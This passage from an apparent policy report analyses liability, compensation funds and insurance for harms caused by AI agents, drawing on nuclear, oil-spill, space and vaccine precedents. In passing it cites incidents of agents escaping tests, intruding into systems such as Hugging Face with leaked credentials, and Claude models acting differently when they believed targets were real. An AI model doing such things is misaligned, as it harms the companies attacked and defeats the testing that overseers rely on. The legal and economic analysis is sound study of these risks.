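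Misuse is not relevant to the incidents of 2026, because no outsider was directing the agents. A law that covered only what agents do without outside direction, as the SAFE AI Act's clause appears to, would not apply to most of Ramakrishnan's examples.

### What lawsuits over fault reveal

If victims do not have to prove carelessness, they have less reason to investigate it. The legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that negligence cases bring out more information about what companies did, which can damage their reputations. Some studies have found that the risk to reputation deters companies more than the money they might have to pay. Earlier lawsuits over cars also helped uncover defects and bring about recalls.

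Ramakrishnan accepts only part of this argument. When a model has plainly malfunctioned, he thinks it unfair to make the victim pay for an investigation so that the public can learn from it. He also doubts that much information would be lost, because victims who want punitive damages still have to show how badly the company behaved. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, have alleged that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a model a day before Google. Many other plaintiffs have made similar allegations, although the courts have not yet decided whether they are true.

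Those plaintiffs are bereaved families who could realistically win large awards. A company that has spent $200,000 cleaning up after an intrusion would probably accept a quick payment and ask few questions. Strict liability for small intrusions would therefore need to come with a separate duty to disclose what happened.

### A separate rule for AI

In *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Boston College Law Review), Henderson (2026) criticises proposals to apply strict liability to all AI. He objects that AI activities have little in common. An exercise treadmill that uses AI is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot, and one rule for both would ignore the difference. He also argues that negligence and product liability have long adapted to new technologies. For possible catastrophes, he prefers legislation written for the particular activity, and he expects insurance to cover most harms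 for which nobody is legally at fault.

Most of the proposals described here avoid the objection about treadmills. Henson would apply strict liability only to dangerous uses, and Tsalidis only to the largest developers and the worst harms. The institute's bill is arguably the kind of tailored legislation that Henderson recommends.

Henderson's remaining objection is harder to answer. He argues that no current theory of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, can justify one system for harm from AI and another for everything else. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines. Under the model bill, a developer whose frontier AI model caused the same disruption would be strictly liable, but a maker of conventional software would not.

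Advocates can reply that the law already has separate rules for explosives and wild animals, because careful handling does not make them safe. On this view, frontier models need separate rules because nobody can reliably predict how they will behave. That is a good reason to treat them differently today, but it would also apply to any equally unpredictable technology, and it would no longer hold if developers learned to control their models.

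### Changing negligence law instead

Ramakrishnan thinks current negligence law is inadequate. He proposes letting a victim who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A more ambitious version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Either change would give the victim much of the benefit of strict liability, but a developer that had taken every sensible precaution could still win.

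Ramakrishnan, who opposes strict liability, would also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. A company hacked by an agent could then claim its clean-up costs even if the agent had damaged nothing physical. In this respect, his proposal would do more for the victims of 2026 than Henson's proposal or the model bill.

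It is unclear how Ramakrishnan's idea would apply to mistaken inferences. A sincere false belief might defeat a claim based on the crime of hacking, as it might under California's anti-hacking statute. But Ramakrishnan would also borrow from the law on intentional wrongs, so a victim could rely on *Ranson v. Kitner*, which held hunters liable for killing a dog they had mistaken for a wolf.

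## Capped liability and compensation funds

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make AI developers liable for a catastrophe without ensuring that they could pay for it. Governments faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s and oil tankers in the 1960s, and made similar bargains with both industries. The industry has to pay for harm even if no one is found at fault, and has to carry insurance or contribute to a shared fund. In return, the law makes one named party, usually the operator, liable on behalf of everyone involved, a rule called channelling. Most of these laws also cap what that party has to pay for one event.

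### The Price-Anderson Act

American companies hesitated to build reactors in the 1950s because a single accident could ruin them and insurers would cover only part of the risk. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out where the money would come from after an accident at a large reactor:

1. The operator's insurance pays the first $500 million.
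2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. An owner whose plants are undamaged pays as much per reactor as the one that had the accident.
3. A 5% surcharge on those contributions can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Congress decides whether to pay for anything above that, and the act does not specify the source of the money.

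Reactor owners owe the $15 billion only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting all of it would take more than six years. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a federal court must approve a plan for ranking the claims once payments exceed 15% of the funds.

After a severe release of radiation, known as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators have to give up most of their legal defences. The commission, which licenses reactors, decides whether an accident qualifies. It ruled that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not qualify, but the insurers still advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

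The industry received the cap in return, and still considers it essential for building new reactors. Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators pay nothing to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of money, perhaps sooner than through an ordinary lawsuit. Claims from an American accident have never exceeded the first $500 million, so the subsidy has cost taxpayers little. But ordinary property insurance excludes nuclear accidents, so if total damages exceeded the cap, families would depend on Congress for the rest.

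### The Paris and Vienna conventions

Many other countries belong to the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes three layers of funding under the Paris system. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the operator's state at least €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million. The minimum total of €1.5 billion is about a tenth of the American amount, although a state can set a higher limit. The Vienna Convention gives each state more freedom to set its own limits. Victims bear any loss above the limits unless a government compensates them.

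Both conventions channel liability more strictly than American law does. In the United States, victims may sue a reactor's supplier, although the operator's coverage pays. Under the conventions, they can generally claim only from the operator, even after a terrorist attack. During the drafting of the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected that this put efficiency ahead of justice, since a negligent supplier would escape liability. Victims benefit because they don't have to work out which of several companies caused the accident.

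The revised Paris Convention on nuclear liability generally gives victims ten years to claim for property damage and thirty for personal injury, because cancers can take decades to appear.

### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japan's 1961 compensation law also makes the operator liable without fault and channels claims to it, but sets no cap. One of its few exceptions is for an exceptionally grave natural disaster. After an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the government concluded that this exception did not apply, and the operator, TEPCO, paid compensation.

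Evacuees from the Fukushima nuclear accident did not have to prove that TEPCO, the plant's operator, had been careless. A government committee published standard amounts of compensation, including ¥100,000 a month for each evacuee's distress, and most people claimed directly from TEPCO instead of suing. Some residents did sue the companies that had built the reactors, including General Electric and Toshiba, but they lost because Japanese law makes only the operator liable.

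The law had required TEPCO to hold only ¥120 billion in insurance or other security, about $1.5 billion at the time. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion. TEPCO could not have paid that and stayed in business, so the government created a public body that supplies the money through government bonds. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators repay it over decades, partly from their customers' electricity bills. The state took control of TEPCO in 2012.

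In practice, TEPCO's assets limited what it could pay. But the lack of a cap helped the evacuees, because they kept a legal claim to their whole loss and the government had to find a way to honour it. American victims would have no such claim above the cap. For a similar accident at three American reactors, the Congressional Research Service puts the limit at $47.8 billion, about half the damage at Fukushima. That figure counts contributions separately for each reactor. If a court treated the three meltdowns as one incident, the limit would be about $16.3 billion.

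### Oil tankers

Oil spills are smaller and more frequent than nuclear accidents, and two industries share the cost. The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds, two organisations that governments manage and the oil industry finances, run the system from London. Their *Explanatory Note* (2025) describes three layers of compensation.

The tanker's registered owner pays first, whether or not it was careless. Its few defences include war and sabotage by a third party. Its cap depends on the ship's size and is set in special drawing rights (SDR), an accounting unit of the International Monetary Fund that was worth about $1.33 in March 2025. For ships of between 5,000 and 140,000 tons, the formula is:

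cap = SDR 4.51 million + SDR 631 × (tonnage − 5,000)

The owner's liability is capped at about SDR 32.9 million ($44 million) for a 50,000-ton tanker and SDR 89.77 million ($119 million) for the largest ships. The owner loses this protection only if it intended the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result. Victims cannot sue the crew, the charterer or the salvage company under the convention, but they can claim directly from the owner's insurer.

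If that is not enough, the 1992 Fund raises the total to SDR 203 million ($270 million). In the 34 countries that have joined a Supplementary Fund, the total rises to SDR 750 million ($997 million), but no spill has required that fund. Victims or their governments bear any loss above these limits.

The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Contributions due in March 2025 came to about 4 pence a tonne, so a refinery that received a million tonnes would have owed about £42,000. Shipowners have also agreed to refund part of what the funds pay. If either industry has borne more than 60% of the total cost, the two have to rebalance their shares, according to the Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* (2025).

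The system's greatest advantage is that it can pay when nobody can find who was responsible. In February 2024 a barge called the Gulfstream capsized off Tobago and spilled more than 4,600 tonnes of oil. It had no insurer, and investigators still do not know who owned it. The tug towing it was detained in Angola and then escaped. The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the 1992 Fund had paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly US$6.5 million) by the end of 2025. No company in Trinidad and Tobago received enough oil in 2024 to owe a contribution, so companies in other countries are paying for the spill.

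That generosity depends on honest reporting. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had failed to file reports of the oil their companies received, and the Dominican Republic was 26 years behind. The fund can delay payments to a government with long-overdue reports, and can bill companies using estimates.

### The Hebei Spirit spill

On December 7, 2007, a crane barge broke loose from its tugs off South Korea and hit the Hebei Spirit, an anchored tanker. About 10,900 tonnes of crude oil leaked. The tanker's owner was liable even though another vessel had drifted into its ship.

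People and businesses filed 127,483 claims totaling 4,227 billion won. The courts rejected more than half of the claims and awarded 432.9 billion won for the rest, according to the IOPC Funds (2019). The two available layers of compensation came to 321.6 billion won, about 74% of the awards. The table shows how the cost was divided, excluding interest.

| Who paid | Billion won | Share of awards |
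|---|---|---|
| The shipowner's insurer | 139.4 | 32% |
| The 1992 Fund | 182.2 | 42% |
| South Korea's government | 111.3 | 26% |

A capped fund cannot safely pay anyone in full until it knows the total claims. In 2016, more than eight years after the spill, the 1992 Fund was still paying only 50% of each established loss (IOPC Funds, 2016). Korean victims did not have to wait for the rest because, under a special law passed in 2008, their government paid the full assessed amounts and then claimed what it could from the insurer and the fund. Public agencies also put their own claims last in the queue. The court proceedings over the shipowner's liability ended only in September 2019.

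The fund then tried to recover its money from Samsung Heavy Industries, which had operated the crane barge. But a court had capped Samsung's liability too, at 5.6 billion won including interest, or about 1.3% of the awards.

The shortfall was much larger for victims of the Prestige, which sank off Spain in 2002 and spilled 63,000 tonnes of oil. The fund's money covered only about 15% of the Spanish claimants' losses. According to the Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023), Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the owner had lost the right to cap its liability and held the insurer liable for up to $1 billion. The insurer has fought the judgment in the English courts.

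### Satellites and Cosmos 954

States themselves are liable for damage from space objects. The 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage*, as published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. A launch can have more than one launching state, including the state that pays for it and the state that provides the site. The treaty does not cap liability. For damage in orbit, the victim has to prove fault.

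A foreign victim's government can claim compensation from the launching state rather than from the private launch company, which benefits the company. The United States requires its launch companies to carry up to $500 million in insurance against third-party claims. If Congress approves, the government covers roughly the next $3 billion, and the company is liable for any loss above that.

The best-known claim under the treaty concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor. It broke up over Canada on January 24, 1978, and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet Union had given Canada no warning and was slow to answer questions about the reactor. Canada's statement of claim, in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), describes fragments with lethal levels of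 radioactivity.

The search and clean-up cost Canada C$13.97 million. According to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70, leaving out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and did not ask for interest. After three rounds of negotiations in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and about a fifth of the cost.

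The agreement, reproduced in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*, calls the payment a "full and final settlement of all matters" connected with the satellite's disintegration. It does not mention the treaty or liability, so the state avoided acknowledging that it owed anything, even though it owed compensation regardless of fault.

Canada could do little to insist on more. The treaty provides for a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both states agree. The treaty covers injury and property damage, and the Soviet Union could question whether debris on nearly empty land had caused either. Canada argued that the radiation had damaged its property by making the land unfit for use. Hacked companies have similar difficulty showing damage when most of their loss is the cost of checking and cleaning systems that still work.

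### Vaccine injuries and New Zealand's accident scheme

No-fault schemes go further and replace most lawsuits with an application to a public body. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the American vaccine market. Its money comes from a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the dose protects against.

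The programme uses a table of vaccines, injuries and time limits. If a listed injury appears within the listed time, the law presumes the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause. Other applicants must prove causation but not carelessness. The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, but limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000, and pays the same for a death. In return, manufacturers gained substantial protection from lawsuits. People must apply to the programme before they can sue, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design at all.

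During the COVID-19 pandemic, Covax, the international programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, set up a similar scheme. Tran points out that the scheme also reached people in conflict zones and in states without working courts or insurance markets. It let manufacturers supply those countries without facing lawsuits in each of them.

New Zealand has had a no-fault compensation fund for accidents of almost every kind since 1974. Anyone injured there can receive treatment and, if unable to work, 80% of lost earnings. Employers, workers and vehicle owners pay for the scheme through levies, and taxpayers cover people without jobs. In exchange, injured people cannot sue for compensation, although they can still seek punitive damages. If an AI agent controlling a drug pump injured a patient in Auckland, the patient would probably receive support without having to prove who was at fault.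 But the AI developer would not have to pay compensation, and the scheme does not cover damaged property, stolen data or purely financial loss.

### What would count as a covered AI event

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version of the nuclear liability system for developers of the most advanced AI models. They alone would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to insure against these events. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also treats nuclear power as the closest parallel, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

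Trout lists several criteria that a law might use to define such an event. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would meet some of them but not others.

| Criterion | Would it cover the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|
| Losses above a set amount | Probably not, at a catastrophic threshold |
| A listed technical failure, such as an agent escaping from a test | Yes |
| A listed type of threat, such as biological or nuclear weapons | No |
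| Harm to listed targets, such as critical infrastructure | Only if the list included software platforms |

Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The ruling on Three Mile Island suggests they are likely even with a technology as well understood as a reactor. Including near misses would make the decision harder, because someone would have to judge what might have happened. The United States has no AI regulator with the nuclear commission's authority to make such a ruling.

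For smaller intrusions, a list like the American vaccine table would work better. It could cover any case where an AI agent entered a computer system without the system owner's permission, and set standard payments for replacing credentials or rebuilding a server. Nobody would have to decide whether the agent had made a mistaken inference or knowingly broken the rules.

### Who would contribute

Trout would channel liability to developers, because they are best placed to prevent a catastrophe. Tran objects that many companies contribute to an AI system and that tracing their contributions may be practically impossible. A small company in a poorer country that adapts someone else's model may also be unable to pay.

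This is a strong argument against channelling liability to deployers, but a weaker one against channelling it to the developer of the underlying model. The oil convention makes the registered owner liable partly because victims can usually identify the owner, and it lets the owner recover the money from whoever was at fault. An AI law could treat developers the same way. Victims who cannot tell whose agent attacked them would still be left out, but a fund like the one that paid for the Gulfstream spill could cover them.

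A nuclear-style pool would be harder to build for AI because there are so few leading developers. To raise $15 billion, 95 reactors would owe $158 million each, while six developers would owe $2.5 billion each. The oil system solves this by charging customers as well. If companies that each spend at least $10 million a year on AI services together spent $50 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $50 million a year, and the smallest contributor would pay $10,000. But the levy would charge careful and careless users at the same rate.

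American reactors below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the shared layer. Their total liability is limited to $560 million, and the federal government pays any part of that amount their insurance does not cover. If an AI scheme excused small developers on the same terms, taxpayers would bear more of the risk from any that built a dangerous model.

### Whether anyone could price the risk

Insurers usually set premiums from past losses, but it is hard to estimate a rare risk from a period without catastrophes. If ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, that record would be consistent, at the usual 5% threshold, with any annual probability up to about 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the expected loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to $26 billion a year.

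Nuclear insurers have had the same problem. Trout explains that they model how an accident could happen and send engineers to inspect the plants. American sites pay about $1.5 million a year on average for $500 million of coverage, enough to pay for one full loss per site about every 330 years, before expenses. Trout expects AI insurers to work similarly and to press for stricter safety rules, since they would probably have to pool their money and would not compete with one another.

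Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, and the reactor stays much the same for decades. A developer can likewise re-run a model thousands of times to see how often it attacks a real target, but may replace that model within months. Tran also points out that a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it. Pooling works best when contributors are unlikely to have accidents at the same time, but thousands of companies using the same model could file claims in the same week.

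Trout's main argument for a cap is that premiums would otherwise be unaffordable. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a cap set well above its assets and backed by insurance would leave victims better off than unlimited liability without insurance. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less. But $200 billion is about 12 times the Price-Anderson limit, and private insurers cover only $500 million per nuclear site, so most of the money would have to come from developers or a government.

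Ordinary intrusions are much easier to price, because companies can add up their clean-up costs. The main uncertainty is how many intrusions there are, since developers have overlooked some and been slow to disclose others. A fund would need the right to inspect developers' logs, just as the oil funds need accurate reports of oil deliveries.

### Public money and international agreement

Tran objects most strongly to public funding. Governments backed vaccines because the public needed them quickly, whereas private companies develop AI mainly for profit. If taxpayers covered the losses, companies would keep the gains and have less reason to be careful. Tran finds a stronger case for public funding where the state takes part, for example by deploying an AI system. The US government already pays for nuclear accidents caused by contractors at Department of Energy facilities, but it can fine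 the contractors for breaking safety rules.

Tran does not propose a particular scheme, partly because rivalry between the United States and China makes a treaty unlikely. Even without such rivalry, agreement can take decades. In 1996, states adopted a convention creating a fund for spills of hazardous chemicals. They revised it in 2010, and the director of the IOPC Funds expects it to take effect in 2027.

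## How each regime affects the decision to deploy cautiously

A deployer has a financial reason to be cautious only if it expects to pay for the harm it causes and can pay less by preventing harm. Compensation regimes differ widely on both points. A compensation fund, for example, could pay every victim without making deployers more careful if each deployer contributes the same amount whether or not it takes precautions.

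### Care level and activity level

Economists distinguish a company's care level, which is how carefully it does something each time, from its activity level, which is how often it does it. For a developer testing AI agents, sealing the network and watching the runs are part of care, while the number of runs is the activity level. The comparison of liability rules on these two points goes back to *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980). A later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), sets out the mathematics.

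Let x be what a deployer spends on care for each run of an agent, p(x) the probability that the run harms someone, and h the size of the harm. More care makes harm less likely, so p falls as x rises. The cost of care and harm together is

x + p(x)h

The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. Beyond x*, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of harm. This is the Hand formula applied to each extra dollar of care.

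Under strict liability, the deployer pays for both the care and the harm, so it spends x* on care, the amount that minimizes their sum. Under negligence, suppose courts require exactly x*. A deployer that spends x* pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. If it spent less, it would pay for all the harm it caused, which would cost it more, so it also chooses x*.

The two rules differ on the activity level. If z runs bring the deployer a benefit of b(z), and nobody else gains from them, society does best when the deployer maximises

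b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

Even with optimal care, each extra run costs society x* in care plus p(x*)h in expected harm. A strictly liable deployer pays both, so it stops when another run is no longer worth the total cost. Under negligence, a careful deployer pays only x* per run, so it runs the system too many times.

Courts could in theory treat an excessive number of runs as negligent, but they would struggle to determine the right number. They have the same difficulty with precautions they cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, and an AI company's equivalent might be how attentively its engineers read alerts. Strict liability encourages such precautions without requiring courts to assess them, because the deployer pays for the harm whatever its cause.

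### A worked example

Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006. Suppose, for illustration, that each caused $1 million of harm, twice the loss assumed earlier for the Hand formula. The expected harm is then about $42.55 a run. Suppose also that a safety check costs $20 a run and prevents 90% of the harm. The check is worth buying because it prevents about $38.30 of expected harm a run, leaving about $4.26. Over all the runs, it would cost $2.8 million and prevent $5.4 million of harm.

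The table shows what each run would cost the deployer under different rules. The first row counts everyone's costs.

| Who pays for the harm | Cost per run without the check | Cost per run with the check | Does the deployer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $42.55 | $24.26 | It should |
| Deployer, under full strict liability | $42.55 | $24.26 | Yes |
| Deployer, if a court is certain to find it negligent without the check | $42.55 | $20.00 | Yes |
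| Deployer, if the chance of that finding is 30% | $12.77 | $20.00 | No |
| Deployer, through ex gratia payments of 5% of the loss | $2.13 | $20.21 | No |
| State, without charging the deployer | $0 | $20.00 | No |
| Deployer, under strict liability when victims trace only 40% of harms | $17.02 | $21.70 | No |

Under negligence, the deployer buys the check if the chance of having to pay compensation without it is above about 47%. The deployer has to pay only if the victim notices the harm, decides to sue and proves carelessness. Once it has bought the check, the deployer ignores the remaining $4.26, so it will do a run worth $22 to it even though the run costs society $24.26.

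With ex gratia payments of 5%, the check saves the deployer only $1.91. The deployer would not buy the check unless payments reached about 52% of the loss. Past payments have often been far lower. The United States paid $6,000 for each death at Kunduz, less than 0.1% of the more than $10 million at which American regulators value preventing a death. Such payments add almost nothing to the many other reasons commanders have to avoid killing civilians. The effect on the activity level is just as large, because at 5% the deployer skips the check and does any run worth more than $2.13, although each run causes $42.55 of expected harm.

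When the state pays the settlement, the deployer has no financial reason to pay for the safety check unless the state recovers the money from the deployer. The state did not do so after Flight 655.

A compensation fund with a flat levy affects how many runs deployers do, but not how much care they take. If the fund charged $42.55 for every run, deployers would stop doing runs worth less than that. But no deployer would save money by buying the check unless the fund gave a discount to those that had it.

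The only cost of harm in the example is compensation. A developer may also buy the check to protect its reputation, keep its permits or avoid damage to its own systems, or because its staff think it is right. Anthropic tightened its testing before any court had ordered it to pay compensation. These motives matter most where compensation is low or uncertain.

### Harm that nobody traces or claims for

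If victims trace only 40% of harms to the deployer, the check saves a strictly liable deployer $15.32 a run, which is less than the check costs, so the deployer does not buy it. A negligence rule does not change that decision. Even if courts always found the deployer careless, they could order payment in only 40% of cases, below the 47% needed to make the check worth buying. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem. It is especially serious with AI agents, because victims may learn of an intrusion only from the company that might have to pay them.

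Some victims know who harmed them but do not sue because it costs too much. In an example from Shavell's survey, an accident that causes $100 of harm is certain unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which cuts the chance to 1%. Suing costs $200, so the victim does not sue, the injurer has no reason to spend the $1, and the victim loses $100. If the injurer expected a lawsuit, it would spend the $1, and the total expected cost, including the occasional suit, would fall from $100 to $4. A company that spends a few thousand dollars cleaning up after an agent is in much the same position as the victim. A cheap claims procedure with standard payments could therefore make deployers more careful, provided the deployer that caused the harm had to fund the payment.

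Strict liability gives developers the strongest incentive to prevent harm, but it also gives them the strongest incentive to hide it and can discourage them from looking for it. In the earlier example, six runs each caused $1 million of harm. If the developer never searches its logs and victims trace 40% of the harm themselves, it expects to pay $2.4 million. If it searches, finds all six runs and tells the victims, it pays $6 million. Searching and disclosing costs it an extra $3.6 million, plus the cost of the search. With ex gratia payments of 5% of the harm, the extra payment would be only $180,000.

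This is only a partial argument against strict liability, because searching also helps the developer prevent the next intrusion, which it would also have to pay for. For a developer that expects to run many more tests, that benefit may outweigh the extra claims, but one that has finished with a model has much less reason to search.

Under negligence, a developer with good records of its precautions can disclose an intrusion without much fear, while a careless one would give victims evidence against it. Disclosure also makes later incidents foreseeable, so a court may expect more care next time. When the state pays compensation, a company risks little of its own money by disclosing, although the government may prefer that it stay silent to avoid diplomatic trouble.

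The standard economic remedy is to divide damages by the chance of detection. If victims trace 40% of harms, damages should be 2.5 times the loss. The deployer's expected payment without the check then returns to $42.55 a run, so the deployer buys the check. But multiplying damages for every harm would punish honest companies most, because they would pay 2.5 times the loss on harms they reported themselves.

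Courts should therefore multiply damages only for harm the deployer hid. For a $1 million loss, a company that discloses pays $1 million. If a company that hides the loss has a 40% chance of having to pay, a multiplier of 2.5 makes its average payment $1 million too, and any higher multiplier makes disclosure cheaper. With a multiplier of three, hiding costs $1.2 million on average. The multiplier would also have to cover harm that a reasonable search would have found, or companies would avoid liability by not looking.

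The multiplier is hard to choose because nobody knows how many intrusions remain hidden. If victims traced only 10% of intrusions, it would have to be ten. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Concealing a known intrusion could qualify, but failing to search the logs often would not, so a statute would probably have to authorise the higher payment. Some states forbid insurance against punitive damages, which helps because the company cannot pass the penalty on to an insurer.

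Sometimes victims know which company was involved but not whether its mistake caused their loss. Courts traditionally award full damages if the probability that it did is above 50%, and nothing otherwise. The missing warning discussed earlier caused 37.5% of attacks, so a developer would never have to pay for leaving it out. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability. On a $1 million loss, each victim would receive $375,000. Some victims would receive too little and others too much, but in total the developer would pay for the harm the missing warning caused.

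Victims who always received full compensation would have less reason to protect themselves. In Shavell's model, careless victims therefore receive no payment. OpenAI's agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials, and such a rule would give platforms a reason to cancel leaked credentials quickly. Reducing the payment instead of denying it would be milder and would leave the developer with more of the cost.

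### Deployers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. This person can lose at most $30,000, so they treat the accident as if that were its full cost. They may take too little care and also take up an activity they should avoid. For example, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

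The problem is worst for rare catastrophes. Suppose one AI intrusion in a thousand shut down vital infrastructure and cost $1 billion. That would add about $42.55 to the expected harm from each run, as much as all the ordinary intrusions. A second safeguard that cost $30 a run and prevented only these catastrophes would be worth buying. But a developer with $10 million in assets would save just $0.43 a run by using the safeguard, because the developer could not lose more than $10 million.

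This problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose a firm has only $500,000 and is considering the original $20 check. Under strict liability, the check would save the firm $19.15 a run, so the firm would not buy it. Under negligence, if courts were certain to require the check, buying it would remove the firm's whole expected payment of $21.28, so the firm would buy it. A liability cap of $500,000 per intrusion would affect a rich company in the same way that a lack of assets affects this firm.

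Whether the leading AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay that much. Smaller start-ups probably could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors.

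Those finances are out of date. By July 2026 the two companies had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. They are now much better able to meet a $20 billion liability, though not all of that revenue would be available to compensate victims. They might still be unable to pay for a catastrophe several times larger. Many businesses that deploy agents have far less money, and an agent deployed by a small business can cause as much damage as one deployed by a large business.

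### Insurance and moral hazard

Insurance replaces the risk of a large loss with a regular premium. It can preserve the incentive to take care if the premium depends on what the deployer does. In the worked example, an insurer that could see whether the deployer had bought the $20 check would charge $42.55 a run without it and $4.26 with it, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. The deployer would buy the check to save $38.30 on its premium.

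An insurer that could not tell which deployers had bought the check would have to charge them all the same premium. A fully insured deployer would then gain nothing from the check and would not buy it. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. Here, the deployer would buy the check only if it bore more than about $522,000 of each $1 million loss.

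Judgment-proof companies also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's 1986 example, 70% of the premium for full cover would go toward losses the person would otherwise not have to pay. Governments can address this by making insurance compulsory. If the developer with $10 million had to insure against the $1 billion catastrophe, its insurer could cut the premium by about $42.55 a run in return for installing the second safeguard. The developer would then save money by spending $30 on the safeguard.

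Compulsory insurance works this way only if the insurer can check the safeguard. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe that care and to weaken it when they cannot. The requirement may also keep companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly argues that insurance for agents settles who pays but risks moral hazard unless liability depends partly on whether someone verified the limits on what the agent could do.

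*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI with Weil's proposed punitive damages for the risk of uninsurable catastrophes. Insurers might then cover liability for "near miss" accidents. Suppose a developer could pay for only $20 billion of the harm from a $100 billion catastrophe, and the same kind of failure caused 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe. Adding $80 million to the damages for each small accident would charge the developer for the missing $80 billion in advance. But a court would have to estimate the ratio of small accidents to catastrophes before any catastrophe had happened.

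### Insurers as monitors

Besides setting prices, insurers can inspect a company's systems, require it to meet safety standards and refuse to pay when it breaks the policy's terms. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. The evidence from other industries is mixed. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper and hide information.

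Trout expects insurers to help most with rare catastrophes that harm strangers, who, unlike customers, can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Founders of young companies may also be too optimistic about disasters they have never seen, and competition pushes them to release models quickly. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes, which is close to what happened seven months later.

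Trout would require AI developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents, preferably through one specialised insurer or a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Members of a mutual would have reason to watch one another because they would pay for each other's losses, as the owners of American reactors do. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement simply by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market but did not fund the research.

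AI changes too fast for insurers to rely on past claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks an agent can finish by itself is doubling about every four months. It proposes basing premiums partly on tests of the agent, much as cyber insurers can use simulated attacks on a client's network. The group behind it includes employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, so many of its members would benefit from a larger insurance market.

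Such tests would let insurers observe how much care a company takes, but only if the tests were realistic, because the Claude models' behavior depended partly on whether they believed their targets were real. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers could require a structured report on the cause before settling a major claim. This would help other companies avoid the same failure if the insurer shared the findings.

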